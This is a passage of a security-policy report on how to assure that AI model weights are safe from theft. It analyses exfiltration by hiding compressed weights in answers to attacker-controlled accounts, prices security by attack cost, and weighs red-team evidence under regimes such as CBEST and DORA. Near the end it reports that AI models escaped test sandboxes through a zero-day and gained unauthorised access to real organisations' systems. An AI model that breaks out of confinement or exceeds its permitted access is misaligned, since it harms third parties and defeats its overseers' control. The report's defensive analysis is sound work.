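*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) points out that a thief can compress a model further than a company normally would. The company needs the model to stay fast and ready to use, while a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with some extra training. The paper estimates that this would make the stolen file 16 to 100 times smaller and shorten the theft from months to days.

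In their model of such a theft, the attacker has already reached the weights and hides pieces of them in answers to accounts it controls. The number of days needed is

T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

Here M is the size of the weights in bits and c is the fraction left after compression. E is the number of bits each account receives per day, s is the share of those bits in which the attacker can hide data, and N is the number of accounts. If the developer has probability p of noticing the theft on any given day, the attacker finishes unnoticed with probability (1 − p)ᵀ.

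Compression therefore also reduces the developer's chance of noticing a theft. The table applies this to a two-terabyte model and a thief who extracts 1 megabit per second. It assumes a 1 percent chance of detection each day and the same 30 percent starting estimate of the chance of theft as before.

| Size of the stolen file | Time to send it | Chance that the developer notices in time | Estimated chance of theft if there is no alarm |
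|---|---|---|---|
| 2 terabytes | 185 days | 84% | 6% |
| 125 gigabytes (16 times smaller) | 12 days | 11% | 28% |
| 20 gigabytes (100 times smaller) | 2 days | 2% | 30% |

A year with no alarm would be good evidence that nobody had stolen the weights over the network if attackers couldn't compress them, but they can, so it is almost no evidence.

The evidence is stronger for the lower end of the range than for the upper end. Brown and colleagues compressed a small, 1.5-billion-parameter model by a factor of 16. After repair, its accuracy on a standard knowledge test was only 1.6 percent lower. The repair took about 0.01 percent as much data as the original training. They also suggest that a 70-billion-parameter model could shrink 160-fold, based on how closely its compressed weights matched the originals, which is weaker evidence than a repaired model that works. Developers may also already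 store their models in compressed form, which would leave a thief less to gain from compressing them further.

RAND anticipated part of this problem. It advised developers to set their limits as if the weights were at least ten times smaller than they are, and preferably smaller still. It also warned that in some models, a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities, whereas Brown and colleagues assume that a partial copy is worth far less than a whole one. At the 100 gigabytes a year in RAND's example, a thief would need two years to take a copy ten times smaller than the original, 15 months for one 16 times smaller, and about ten weeks for one 100 times smaller.

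A developer that wanted to resist theft for two years even in the last case could send out only 10 gigabytes a year. Brown and colleagues assume a typical user receives about ten pages of text a day, or roughly 30 kilobytes. At that rate, 10 gigabytes would serve about 900 people. Compressing the answers to 3 percent of their size would raise this to about 30,000, still far too few for a popular chatbot. The limit could be looser if the thief had to hide the weights in genuine answers and could use only a small share of the data. But the assessor would then have to estimate that share, and the claim would again depend on the attacker's skill.

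Network limits also can't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a storage drive, and Brown and colleagues leave such thefts out of their model. RAND's SL5 benchmark requires several people to approve anything that leaves the isolated network, and the storage devices used must hold no more than a hundredth of the weights. A copy compressed 100 times would just fit on one device, so the approvers would have to know what was on it to stop the theft.

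Finally, developers themselves copy the weights, for instance when they open a new data centre. A connection of 100 gigabits per second can carry two terabytes in under three minutes. Monitoring staff expect a large flow of data during such a transfer, so an attacker who can change the destination or add a second one may not need to hide anything. RAND recommends that several people, including a senior executive, approve every full copy, and that the developer record each one. An assessor can then compare the approvals with the copies on the developer's machines, but this check would not find a copy on someone else's machines.

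## Measuring security by what an attack would cost

If nobody can prove that the weights are safe from every attacker, an assessor could instead state what it would cost to steal them. Anyone with enough money and time can break into almost any system, so on this view "secure" means little without a price. A price also answers Herley's complaint about empty claims, because a single cheaper break-in would prove the stated price wrong. Customers and regulators can then compare that price with what the weights are worth to a thief.

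### Effort in place of time

Engineers describe a machine's reliability by how long it runs before it fails. In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) proposed describing a system's security by how much effort attackers spend before they get in. They argued that time is the wrong measure because a system that nobody attacks can run indefinitely without a breach. Effort includes money, working hours and skill, as well as work the defender never sees, such as practising on another copy of the same product. It also includes bribes, which take no time to offer but are more likely to succeed when they are larger.

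They were reacting to the US government's "Orange Book", which graded systems by the safeguards their designers had built in. Nobody could tell whether a higher grade meant better resistance to attack. RAND's benchmarks likewise specify controls without establishing how well those controls resist attack.

If E is the effort that the next breach will take, the chance that the system withstands an attack of effort e is

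R(e) = P(E > e)

In the simplest case, each extra dollar an attacker spends is as likely to produce a breach as the last one. The probability that the system withstands an attacker who spends e dollars is then R(e) = exp(−e/m), where m is the average cost of a breach. If m is $1 million, an attacker who spends $1 million has a 63 percent chance of getting in, and one who spends $100,000 still has a chance of almost 10 percent. Anyone who certifies that an attack would cost "$1 million" would therefore have to specify whether this is an average or a minimum.

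Littlewood and colleagues doubted that real attacks are this simple. Attackers try their most promising ideas first, so later dollars achieve less, but they also learn about the system as they go, which has the opposite effect. The two effects may or may not cancel out. The simple formula also treats ten attackers with $100,000 each as equal to one attacker with $1 million. This is implausible for attacks on model weights, because a thousand hobbyists with $1,000 each could not tamper with chips at the factory.

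They advised starting with modestly protected systems, since only those are breached often enough to study. Research on extremely reliable software had made little progress for the same reason.

### Students as attackers

Some of the same researchers then tried to collect data. *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993) describes an experiment in which students at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden attacked a working network of 22 computers over seven weeks. Thirteen students took an active part and filed 25 reports of breaches. They all had ordinary accounts and could physically reach the workstations.

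Nine students restarted a workstation in a mode that gave them full control of it, and seven of them then took over the whole network. Another student recorded other people's keystrokes and collected 28 passwords, including the system administrator's. The administrator hardly noticed the experiment. The only step he took that was definitely a response to an attack was restoring the main password after a student changed it.

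The researchers most wanted to measure effort, but they had more trouble with it. One password-guessing program ran for about 24 hours on all 22 computers, and it was unclear how to add that to an hour of a student's thinking. Students worked on several attacks at once, left much of their planning time out of their reports, and disagreed about what counted as one attack. The researchers also could not quantify experience. Some students lost interest once they had full control, because it had been so easy.

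Jonsson and Olovsson (1997), in *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, used data from intrusion experiments to divide an attack into three phases. Attackers first learn about the system, then try standard methods, and finally have to invent new ones. Breaches are expected to be rare in the first and last phases. In the middle phase, the times between breaches followed an exponential distribution, so methods from reliability engineering might work for that phase.

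This is encouraging for anyone estimating the cost of an attack by ordinary criminals, who mostly use standard methods. A top-tier attacker that runs out of standard methods has the resources to stay in the inventive phase for years, and the experiments provide the least evidence about that phase. Even for ordinary attacks, the pattern may not hold. *A Large-Scale Study of the Time Required to Compromise a Computer System* (2014) covered all intrusions detected on more than 260,000 computers over almost three years, and found that a log-normal curve, which allows for more very long gaps, fitted the times between intrusions significantly better.

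### Letting a market set the price

*Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (Schechter, 2002) measures security by the "cost to break", the lowest expected cost for anyone to find and exploit a vulnerability in a system. This avoids having to add up hours and skill, because the price of a working exploit already reflects what the seller thinks they were worth. Schechter wrote that people, not "omnipotent adversaries", break into systems, and people respond to money.

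Schechter described two ways to measure what it costs to break a product. If a company buys a working exploit for a competitor's product, it shows that breaking the product costs no more than the price it paid, because a criminal could have bought the same exploit. To measure its own product, the company offers a reward for every new vulnerability and repairs each one until the reports stop. If the reward then goes unclaimed, Schechter argued, the cost to break is at least as high as the reward. The company can start with a small reward and raise it slowly to avoid overpaying for vulnerabilities that are easy to find. The encryption company RSA had already offered up to $200,000 to anyone who could break its keys.

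Some exploit prices are public. RAND gives the example that an exploit that runs an attacker's code through the Chrome browser might cost $500,000 to buy or develop. Apple raised its top reward to $2 million in 2025, according to *What Is a Bug Worth?*, an overview of the exploit market. That reward is for a full chain, a set of exploits that together take over a device.

These prices are for components of an attack. An exploit chain for a phone might give an attacker one employee's messages, and the attacker would still have to get from there to the weights. But even ten chains at $2 million each would cost $20 million, about a tenth of the nearly $200 million that Google reportedly spent on training Gemini Ultra.

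### How certifiers score an attack

Certifiers of security chips already use a form of this measure, with points instead of dollars, under Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), a draft update of the EU's rules from its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, explains how evaluators score an attack on five main factors: time, expertise, knowledge of the product's design, access to samples, and equipment. They add points if they needed special test versions of the chip. They score each factor twice, once for finding the attack and once for repeating it on another chip with the first attacker's instructions.

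An invented attack might score as follows.

| Factor | Rating | Points for finding | Points for repeating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Over a month to find, under a day to repeat | 5 | 3 |
| Expertise | An expert to find it, a proficient person to repeat it | 5 | 2 |
| Knowledge | Public information only | 0 | 0 |
| Access | Fewer than 10 samples | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised, costing €10,000 to €200,000 | 3 | 4 |
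| Total | | 13 | 9 |

The total of 22 points places the attack in one of five categories. FMV, the Swedish defence agency that also certifies IT products, lists them as Basic, Enhanced-Basic, Moderate, High and Beyond High. The claim at AVA_VAN.5, the top grade for vulnerability analysis, is that the product resists attackers with High potential. It does not cover attacks rated Beyond High. *Scheme Note 22* (2022), from the Swedish Certification Body for IT Security, confirms that evaluators need not test attacks that require more than the claimed level of attack potential.

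A limit of this kind keeps the certificate from overclaiming, but the scale ends far below RAND's top class, OC5. An attack that takes five months gets as many points for time as one that takes two years, and a single machine worth €300,000 gets as many points for equipment as one worth €30 million. ENISA expects testing a new chip from scratch for AVA_VAN.5 to take about three person-months. A thousand specialists working on an OC5 operation for one year would put in 12,000 person-months, 4,000 times as much.

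Chips also suit this method unusually well because an evaluator can obtain many identical samples, destroy some of them and certify a design that will stay the same. An AI developer's network is a single installation that changes every week, and the evaluator cannot take it apart.

### Eighty evaluations and one flaw

Even with these advantages, evaluators missed a serious flaw for 14 years. In 2024 Thomas Roche of the security company NinjaLab published EUCLEAK, an attack on the cryptographic software that Infineon supplies with its security chips. The time that one calculation in that software took varied slightly with secret values. Roche recorded a chip's electromagnetic emissions for a few minutes, worked out the secret key, and could then clone a YubiKey, a widely used token for logging in to websites. By NinjaLab's count, the flaw went unnoticed in about 80 Common Criteria evaluations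 at the highest level.

The attack is difficult. It requires the token itself, expensive equipment, custom software and considerable skill, and NinjaLab still advised people to keep using their tokens. Every certificate remained technically true if the attack was difficult enough to score as Beyond High, but that seems unlikely. Germany's security agency had certified some products that apparently contained the flaw, and heise online's *EUCLEAK* reports that they had to be certified again because they met the criteria only with updated software.

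Eighty clean evaluations are weaker evidence if they aren't independent. If each had even a 5 percent chance of finding the flaw, independently of the others, the chance that all 80 would miss it was 0.95⁸⁰, or less than 2 percent. Either each evaluation's chance was much lower than 5 percent, or the evaluations were far from independent. The second explanation is plausible because under the rules, evaluators of a product built on a certified chip generally rely on the chip's existing certification and do not repeat that work. A mistake in the first evaluation can therefore pass into dozens of later ones.

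Roche notes in *EUCLEAK*, his slides on the attack of the same name, that NinjaLab had already published a similar weakness in security chips from another manufacturer, NXP, in 2021.

### A ceiling where a certificate needs a floor

The chips were just as vulnerable the day before Roche found the flaw as the day after. Only the estimate of what an attack would cost had changed. Let c(a) be the cost of an attack a. What the owner wants to know is the cost of the cheapest attack:

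C = min c(a), over every possible attack a

If a test team steals the weights for $2 million, it has shown that the cheapest successful attack costs at most $2 million. But a certificate has to state that any successful attack would cost at least some amount. To establish that, the assessor has to rule out every cheaper attack, including those that nobody has thought of.

Closing a known attack route doesn't establish a minimum cost for theft. If the team finds a $2 million route and the developer closes it, a $50,000 route that the team missed may still be open. The $2 million figure also stops being an upper bound, because that route no longer works.

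Cryptographers have the same difficulty, since they too calculate the effort an attack requires based on the best methods they know. They can put more trust in the result because many people have worked on the same public mathematical problems for decades. Outsiders cannot study an AI developer's internal network that way, and the developer would be unwise to let them.

Schechter's unclaimed reward is the most serious attempt to set a lower bound on the cost of an attack. It works only if the people who could find a flaw know about the reward and would rather have it than use the flaw or sell it elsewhere. An intelligence officer who finds a way to get the weights will not report it for $2 million. The reward also doesn't cover methods that outsiders can't legally try, such as bribing staff.

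Searchers must also judge their chances correctly. If a search costs $100,000 and succeeds one time in ten, finding a flaw costs $1 million on average, and a $2 million reward makes the search worthwhile. Searchers who wrongly put their chances at one in a hundred would want $10 million, so they stay away. The reward then goes unclaimed, and finding a flaw appears to cost at least $2 million, twice the true average.

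An unclaimed reward is better evidence about criminals than about top-tier attackers, because criminals hire from much the same pool of people the reward attracts and also care about money. A similar limit applies to measuring in dollars the safeguards that stop people misusing AI models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) put the cost of defeating these safeguards at about $58 for the weakest model tested. For the models the researchers could not break, it gave only a statistical minimum, which holds for attackers who search as they did.

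### Tools a state already owns

RAND's second objection would apply even if the assessor knew the cheapest attack. The price of an exploit is the cost of acquiring it, but a state keeps its exploits and uses them repeatedly. The relevant figure is therefore the additional cost of the next attack.

Suppose that an exploit costs $500,000 and that each use carries a 5 percent chance of losing it, because a victim notices and the vendor repairs the flaw. The attacker can expect to use it 20 times before having to replace it, so each use costs about

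$500,000 × 0.05 = $25,000

The 5 percent is only an illustration, but repeated use is realistic because Ablon and Bogart found that exploits stay secret for nearly seven years on average. A state that runs a hundred OC4 operations a year, with one such exploit in each, would spend $2.5 million a year on them, compared with $50 million at list price.

A state has already paid for more than exploits. RAND cites a US Department of Defense budget of at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, with another $2.6 billion for training, and an estimate of $400 million to $800 million for North Korea. That money buys trained staff, servers and access to other companies' networks, most of which the state can reuse against its next target. Schechter noticed this problem in a footnote, where he suggested that a system costing at least $1,000 to break is strong enough to protect $100, as long as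 the thief cannot spread the cost over ten or more thefts.

Defenders have some influence over this discount. If better monitoring raised the chance of losing the exploit from 5 to 50 percent, each use would cost $250,000, and an attacker might save the exploit for a more valuable target. But model weights may well be that target, and an OC5 operation can spend up to $1 billion, of which even the full $500,000 is 0.05 percent.

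The smartcard rules partly account for reuse. Evaluators score discovery and repetition separately, so they can see when an attack is hard to find but easy to repeat. If discovery reveals a master key that all the chips share, they award no points for repetition. The work of developing a new type of attack counts towards the score only until a date that the certifiers set, after which they assume that attackers have it. But certifiers can't set a date for attacks they don't know about, such as a state's private tools.

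### Cheaper labour

Any estimate of an attack's price also goes out of date, and in 2026 the cost of skilled work was falling quickly. Anthropic reported in September that AI had "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-sponsored operations and individuals. A politically motivated hacker, several criminals and a state spy had each attacked many victims in sustained campaigns that would have taken many skilled people a year earlier.

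One criminal used ten rented cloud servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords and keys that programmers had left in them. Another broke into a software provider and then took about 34 hours to extract more than 2,100 sets of login tokens belonging to over 40 organisations, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In a third case, an attacker went from one stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. Some of the attackers did not pay for the AI. One ran further attacks for about three weeks using an AI key stolen from a victim's supplier.

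Anthropic picked these cases because they were notable and says they are not typical. It gives no dollar costs, and the victims did not have SL4 defences. The cases are good evidence that the labour needed to attack ordinary companies has become cheaper, but weaker evidence about the cost of stealing well-guarded weights.

AI can also lower the cost of reuse. Defenders used to raise spies' costs by detecting their tools, which forced the spies to build new ones. The Russian group with the self-rewriting malware had largely automated that rebuilding. In the earlier calculation, if AI cut the cost of replacing the exploit from $500,000 to $50,000, each use would cost $2,500. To restore the old cost per use, defenders would have to make the attacker ten times as likely to lose the exploit.

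A points score is no more stable. Suppose AI lets a merely proficient person find the invented smartcard attack in less than a week. The points for expertise and for time would each fall from 5 to 2, lowering the total from 22 to 16 without any change to the chip. ENISA expects the equipment tables in its draft to need revision as tools become cheaper and more widely available. For the same reason, a certificate based on cost would need to be valid for only a short time, and an assessor would have to recalculate the price when a much stronger AI model came out.

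### What a price can do

Cost estimates are more useful for comparing systems than for certifying one. If the same team, using the same methods, reaches one developer's weights for $300,000 and fails to reach another's with $2 million, the second developer's weights are probably harder to steal, at least for attackers like that team. Schechter's stricter test requires the upper bound on the cost of breaking one product to be below the lower bound for the other. Few comparisons between AI developers would pass that test, but a regulator deciding which company to inspect first does not need that much certainty.

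A developer can also repeat the measurement every year. If the same task cost the test team $300,000 last year and $100,000 this year, the system has become easier to attack, even if every control is still in place. The reason may be a careless change to the network, or that the team now has better AI.

Attack costs also help a developer decide what to fix first. If it knows of three routes to the weights, costing $300,000, $350,000 and $5 million, closing the cheapest raises the known cost of a theft by only $50,000. That cost reaches $5 million only when the first two are closed, so spending on the third can wait until then.

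A high cost can deter attackers who have budgets and want a profit. A criminal group that could sell the weights for $5 million, and expects a $1 million attack to succeed one time in ten, would spend $1 million to earn $500,000 on average, so it would probably choose another target. A high cost may also deter a state's routine operations, because an agency with a hundred targets a year can move on to an easier one, including a competitor with a similar model. It does not deter a state that has made one developer's weights a top priority, because that state is not seeking a profit and has already set aside the money.

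## Red-team results as evidence

When a red team reaches the weights, the developer learns that a path to them existed and what resources the attack took. When the team fails, the strength of the evidence depends on q, the team's chance of finding a path if there is one. If the developer starts out 90 percent confident that a path exists, Bayes' rule lowers that confidence after a failed attempt to 82 percent if q is 50 percent, and to 47 percent if q is 90 percent. Lowering it to 10 percent with a single test would require a q of almost 99 percent.

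Nobody can observe q directly. It depends on who attacks, how long they have, what they know and what they are allowed to do, and the company under test usually helps set these conditions.

### Setting up an exercise

Financial regulators have published detailed rules for such exercises. Since 2014, UK regulators have used the CBEST scheme, in which professional testers attack the live systems of banks, insurers and other important financial firms. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* is the guide for firms that take part. The European Central Bank followed in 2018 with TIBER-EU, according to DORA TLPT's *TLPT, CBEST and TIBER-EU*. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) then made such tests compulsory for the EU's most important financial firms. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the detailed rules, which follow TIBER-EU closely.

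In CBEST, the firm hires its own attackers and would presumably prefer a clean report. The Bank of England therefore accredits the testing companies, and firms and testers must report each other if they suspect manipulation. The guide lists ways a firm might cheat, such as leaving vulnerable systems out of the test, warning its security staff, or pressing the testers for a favorable result. DORA lets firms use their own employees as testers if the authority approves, but they must use outside testers for at least every third test.

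DORA also requires outside teams to have at least a manager with five years' experience and two testers with two years each. This keeps out beginners, but a team of that size would put in only 36 person-weeks over the minimum 12-week test, a tiny fraction of the work behind an OC5 operation.

The length of the test matters even if the testers are as skilled as the real attackers. Suppose a team has an even chance of finding an existing path within 12 weeks, and would keep searching at the same rate. Its chance of finding the path within two years, the period in the informal reading of SL5, would be more than 99 percent. A 12-week test could therefore easily find nothing, and an equally skilled attacker could still get in before a two-year certificate expires. CBEST's attack phase lasts about 14 weeks.

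Both schemes make up for some of the missing time with "leg-ups". If the testers get stuck, the few managers who know about the exercise can give them information or access to skip a step and try the next. CBEST's testers must record any such help in their report. Otherwise, a reader might mistake an assisted attack for a complete one.

Testers also need to know something about their target. In CBEST, a separate company first studies the firm as an attacker would, and the firm helps by describing its important systems and any recent attacks. If that company finds a serious weakness, the firm can repair it immediately, but the testers may then act as if it were still there. Without this rule, a firm could improve its result by fixing only the weaknesses found before the test.

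Under DORA, the test must include at least three attack scenarios, and at most one may go beyond threats that current intelligence supports. This makes sense for banks, which mostly need to withstand attacks that have already happened to someone else. For model weights, the same limit would leave little room to test the unfamiliar methods that distinguish top-tier attackers.

Where the test starts can change q a great deal. Suppose that, if a path exists, a team has a 30 percent chance of getting into the developer's network and then a 60 percent chance of reaching the weights. If the team starts outside the network, q is 18 percent, and a clean result lowers the assessor's probability that a path exists from 90 percent to only 88. If the team starts inside with an ordinary employee's account, q is 60 percent, and a clean result lowers that probability to 78 percent.

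Most staff don't know the test is happening. The European Commission reasons that security staff who knew would be more alert than usual, which would change the outcome. If they notice the attack, the managers who know about the test can stop the alarm from spreading and find a way for the test to continue. The assessor then learns whether the defenders noticed this team and how far a quieter one might have got.

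The organisers also have to define success. Testers in CBEST and DORA exercises pursue "flags", specific goals in important systems. For model weights, a flag could be a harmless file stored next to the weights under the same protection. Testers will succeed more often if they only have to open the file than if they must also copy it out unnoticed. A developer that wants a clean result can choose the harder goal, or use a file as large as the weights, although a real thief could compress the weights first.

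Finally, someone other than the developer has to receive the results. Suppose an attack path exists and a developer privately hires four teams, each with an independent, even chance of finding it. The chance that at least one team reports nothing is 94 percent. If the developer publishes only a clean report, a reader who was 90 percent sure that a path exists, and who knows how the report was chosen, should still be 89 percent sure. In CBEST, the regulator follows the project from the start and can demand draft reports, so a firm cannot quietly discard a bad result.

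### What banks' results show

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) reports 469 successful tactics across 13 assessments, or about 36 per assessment. Each tactic is one step in an attack, such as stealing a password or moving to another computer, so the total is not the number of systems testers took over. Many of the weaknesses were basic. Some firms had not installed security updates, staff kept passwords in spreadsheets, and helpdesks did too little to check who was calling.

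These are large institutions that take security seriously and have regulators who may order a test, yet private testers still found plenty to exploit in a few months. Teams with this record would probably have found basic weaknesses at an AI developer too, so a clean result would be meaningful evidence that the developer can resist ordinary attackers.

A CBEST result would tell the assessor much less about resistance to state attackers. The testers often imitate highly capable states, but copying a state's known methods doesn't give them its private tools or its patience. The scheme partly allows for this by having the testers give their opinion, at the end, of what they could have achieved with more time and resources. That opinion is useful advice for the firm, but a certificate that relied on it would rest on another expert judgement instead of a test result.

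CBEST has no pass mark and therefore no failure rate. Each tested firm draws up a plan to fix its weaknesses, and the regulator follows the work for six to twelve months or longer. Firms take part when the regulator asks them to, when they volunteer, or sometimes after an incident.

DORA, as reproduced in Springlex's *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT* (2022), requires a test at least every three years, though the authority can ask a firm to test more or less often. Afterwards the firm receives an official attestation. This depends on whether the firm followed the testing rules rather than on how secure it is, so a bank whose testers reached every target can still receive one. *DORA TLPT* explains that the attestation is meant to let other EU countries recognise the test.

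### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

Security exercises at US nuclear plants have a clearer standard for failure. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines a "design basis threat", a description of the attackers that a plant must be able to defeat. The Energy Policy Act of 2005 requires the NRC to evaluate security at each plant at least every three years, including through force-on-force exercises. In these exercises, mock attackers with simulated weapons try to reach and disable equipment that protects the reactor core, and the plant's guards try to stop them.

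This is much closer to outcome-based assurance than an inspection of fences and cameras is. The claim is about a specific class of attacker, and a regulator can see for itself if the defence fails. It is probably the best precedent for testing AI developers against a defined opponent.

The NRC's rules do not require plants to protect against attacks by "an enemy of the United States", which includes foreign governments. Defending against those is the state's job. A developer seeking SL5 certification is asking for assurance against the kind of attacker that the nuclear rules exclude.

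The exercises also involve fewer unknowns. Attackers have to cross the ground between the fence and the reactor, and both sides understand what rifles and explosives can do. The guards may face an unexpected plan but are unlikely to face a weapon that nobody on their side has heard of. In a test of an AI developer's network, the attackers could use a vulnerability unknown to the defenders.

| Regime | How often | Who attacks | What a good result supports |
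|---|---|---|---|
| CBEST | At the regulator's request, by agreement with a volunteer, or after an incident | An accredited company that the firm hires | No formal pass; the firm fixes the weaknesses found |
| DORA | At least every three years, unless the authority changes the interval | Outsiders, or approved internal testers | An attestation that the test followed the rules |
| Nuclear force-on-force | At least every three years | Mock attackers | The guards can defeat the design basis threat |

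### Break-ins at Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026, the security start-up Cathedral said that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, reported that the agents got in through other companies' sales, HR and IT software. According to Cathedral's draft report, they reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models. The attack took place under a programme that lets outside researchers test Anthropic's systems and report what they find.

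Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed a limited set of systems, but said Cathedral never reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations. Anthropic also said that Cathedral had overstated what the findings meant for national security. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to a minimum, as good research practice requires.

Cathedral and Anthropic could both be right about the facts. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Cathedral spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before it gave up and turned to a supplier's. The 12 hours may therefore cover only the part of the attempt that worked. Any attacker can switch to an easier route in the same way, so those days of failure are weak evidence of how long Anthropic as a whole would hold out.

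The case is neither a pass nor a failure for the security of the weights. Cathedral did not reach them, but that would be a null result only if it had tried to, with permission and enough time. The break-in did show that a company only months old could get a foothold at a leading developer, so a test of the weights can reasonably start with the testers already inside.

Anthropic said its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. This counts in Anthropic's favour, although the agents had by then reached sensitive messages. Anthropic also complained that Cathedral had not disclosed all of its testing. An assessor should want the full record too, because the failed attempts would help show which of Anthropic's defences had worked.

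Rao (2026) reported a similar case in September in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*. Researchers in a bug-hunting programme used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI's ChatGPT systems. This refutes any claim that those systems were secure against outside researchers with commercial AI, although breaking into them is not the same as copying the weights.

Bug-hunting programmes are good at producing such refutations because they pay for successes, but they are much less useful for estimating q. A researcher who finds nothing usually has nothing to submit, so the organiser may be unable to tell one success after two attempts from one after two thousand. To use failures as evidence, the organiser has to record who tried, for how long and against which systems.

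### Giving the testers a better chance

A developer that expects to pass has a reason to make the test harder, because a clean result is more convincing when q is high. Starting the testers inside the network is one of the cheapest ways to do this. UK regulators also value tests that simulate insiders or compromised suppliers, because they examine the controls behind the outer defences.

If the testers then reach the weights, the developer may object that they had help. The objection has some merit, because the test has proved only the second half of an attack path. But if the testers fail, the result covers everyone who might gain the same access by any means, including a recruited employee.

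The developer can also give the testers its design documents, source code and network plans. The testers then spend their weeks attacking the systems instead of working out how they are laid out, and may notice mistakes that an outsider would take months to find. The test is still realistic, because a state might steal the same documents before attacking. But the testing company then holds a guide to the developer's defences, which makes it a target too.

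Government testers could narrow the gap in skill and tools. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, outlined three ways to enforce security standards at AI developers. Only the strictest, which would need a new law, included independent government penetration tests. The other two relied on vulnerability scans and audits by outside assessors. Mitch, Malone and colleagues also suggested giving developers access to government testing without a new compulsory regime.

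An intelligence agency's team is the closest match to a top-tier attacker that a developer can lawfully invite to test its defenses. The team may know of zero-days that no private company has, but it may not want to use them because every use on a company's network risks exposing them. If the team holds back its best tools, the test has a lower q than the agency's reputation suggests, and the agency is unlikely to tell the public how much was held back. The team also knows its own agency's methods better than those of the foreign services that the developer has to resist.

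AI agents can raise q without this secrecy. They are cheap enough to run that testers can try many routes a human team would have to skip, and strong models are becoming easier for testers to get. In October 2026 Anthropic expanded a programme that gives vetted security professionals access to its most powerful models with fewer safeguards, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). Finley's account of Mythos's results on classified US systems suggests what such models can add.

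Agents may even find zero-days during the test. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had used a zero-day to break out of an isolated test environment and had then got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes a review, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure, that found three cases in which a Claude model had reached the internet during an evaluation and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

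These incidents are strong evidence of the agents' ability, but they also pose a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the agents as testers. A developer can permit attacks on its own network but not on a supplier's, and an agent that follows the easiest route may cross into the supplier's. The organisers can confine the agent more tightly, but that closes off routes a real attacker would take.

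Using AI agents also makes it harder to keep tests independent. If a developer has already used a model to find and fix vulnerabilities, a test team using the same model will probably find little. That result would partly reflect real improvements from the earlier repairs, but it would add little evidence about flaws the model cannot recognise. A different model or a human team might be more informative, even if it were weaker overall.

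### How far a clean test can go

All these improvements help only on routes that the testers may use. CBEST, for instance, may leave out physical attacks, and no organiser can lawfully threaten employees' families. If a path to the weights exists, q is therefore the product of two chances:

q = P(the testers may use the path) × P(they find it, given that they may use it)

The table shows what remains of an assessor's belief in a path after a clean test. The inputs are illustrative.

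| Chance that the path is within the rules | Chance that the team finds it if so | q | Belief after a clean test, from 90% | Belief after a clean test, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 40% | 84% | 38% |
| 80% | 90% | 72% | 72% | 22% |
| 80% | 100% | 80% | 64% | 17% |
| 95% | 90% | 86% | 57% | 13% |
| 95% | 100% | 95% | 31% | 5% |

If an assessor starts out 90 percent sure that a path exists, and testers who may try 80 percent of the likely paths find none, the assessor should still think that one probably exists. With a team that would find an open path nine times in ten, the assessor would be 72 percent sure. Making the team perfect would lower that to 64 percent, but opening further routes to the existing team would lower it to 57 percent. The developer can lawfully open some of those routes by letting the testers start beyond the forbidden step.

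The last row is the best case for certifying based on a test. An assessor who has inspected a good design and puts the chance of a path at 50 percent could lower that estimate to 5 percent after the test. For attackers up to OC3, an assessor might be able to defend similar figures. For OC5, the assessor would have to show that the testers could find nearly every path that a leading state could, including paths that depend on methods the testers have never seen.

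Several tests would relax that requirement if they were independent. Starting from 90 percent, two clean tests with a q of 90 percent each would lower the probability to 8 percent. With a q of 50 percent, it would take seven clean tests to get below 10 percent. UK regulators strongly encourage firms to change testing companies between assessments, partly because different companies use different techniques. But changing companies cannot help find a route that the rules bar all of them from testing.

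A team's record can also make its failure to break in more informative. Suppose an assessor is 90 percent sure that a system is vulnerable. The assessor thinks the team testing it is equally likely to be strong, with a 90 percent chance of breaking into a vulnerable system, or weak, with a 10 percent chance. A clean test would lower the assessor's belief that the system is vulnerable to 82 percent. If the team had previously broken into the same developer's system, the assessor would be 90 percent sure that the team was strong. Once the developer had repaired that fault, a clean test by the same team would lower a 90 percent belief that the system was still vulnerable to about 62 percent.

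If a red team breaches a developer's defenses and then fails to breach them again after repairs, that developer may have better evidence of security than one whose defenses no red team has breached. The first breach may have relied on an easy mistake, though, in which case it shows little about whether the same team could find a harder way in.

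## Certificates that claim less

An assessor who has inspected a developer's controls and watched a red team fail still has far too little evidence to certify that the developer is secure against top-tier attackers. The assessor can certify a narrower claim, but that is useful only if customers and regulators learn more from it than from the developer's own announcements.

### Three claims of rising strength

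| Claim | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Controls claim | "These controls were working from January to June." | Records of the period, inspection of the equipment, attempts to get round each control |
| Test claim | "This system withstood this team, with this budget, on these dates." | A full account of the exercise, including any help, restrictions and failed attempts |
| Resistance claim | "This system will withstand OC4 attackers until 31 December 2027." | Reasons to think that every route open to such attackers will fail for the whole period |

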